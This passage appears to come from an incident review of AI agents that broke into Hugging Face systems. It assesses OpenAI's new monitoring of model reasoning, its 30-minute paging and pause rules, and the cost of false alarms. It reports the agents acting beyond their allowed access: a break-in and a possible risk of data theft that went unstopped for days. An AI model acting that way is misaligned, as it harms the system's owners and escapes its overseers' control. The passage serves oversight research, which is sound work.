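After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began extending its monitoring of reasoning to training and evaluation runs, aiming to cover all work in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if the teams can't establish within the next 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In August it was also developing a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

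If both steps took the full 30 minutes, agents working at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack would take about 290 more actions before anyone stopped them. That would be much faster than the eleven days between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert on 19 July, but it could still be too slow to prevent data theft.

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI improved its detection methods with hindsight. METR did not check the claim, because OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside the agreed scope of its investigation. A day's warning may also not be enough, since staff had two weeks' warning in June.

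The rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the earlier alarm. In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a serious alert stops the work unless staff can show that the alert is false. This is practical only if false alarms are rare. At the 1% rate in the first table, if every flag paged staff, they would have to disprove nearly 10,000 false alarms per million actions, each within half an hour, or keep stopping legitimate work.
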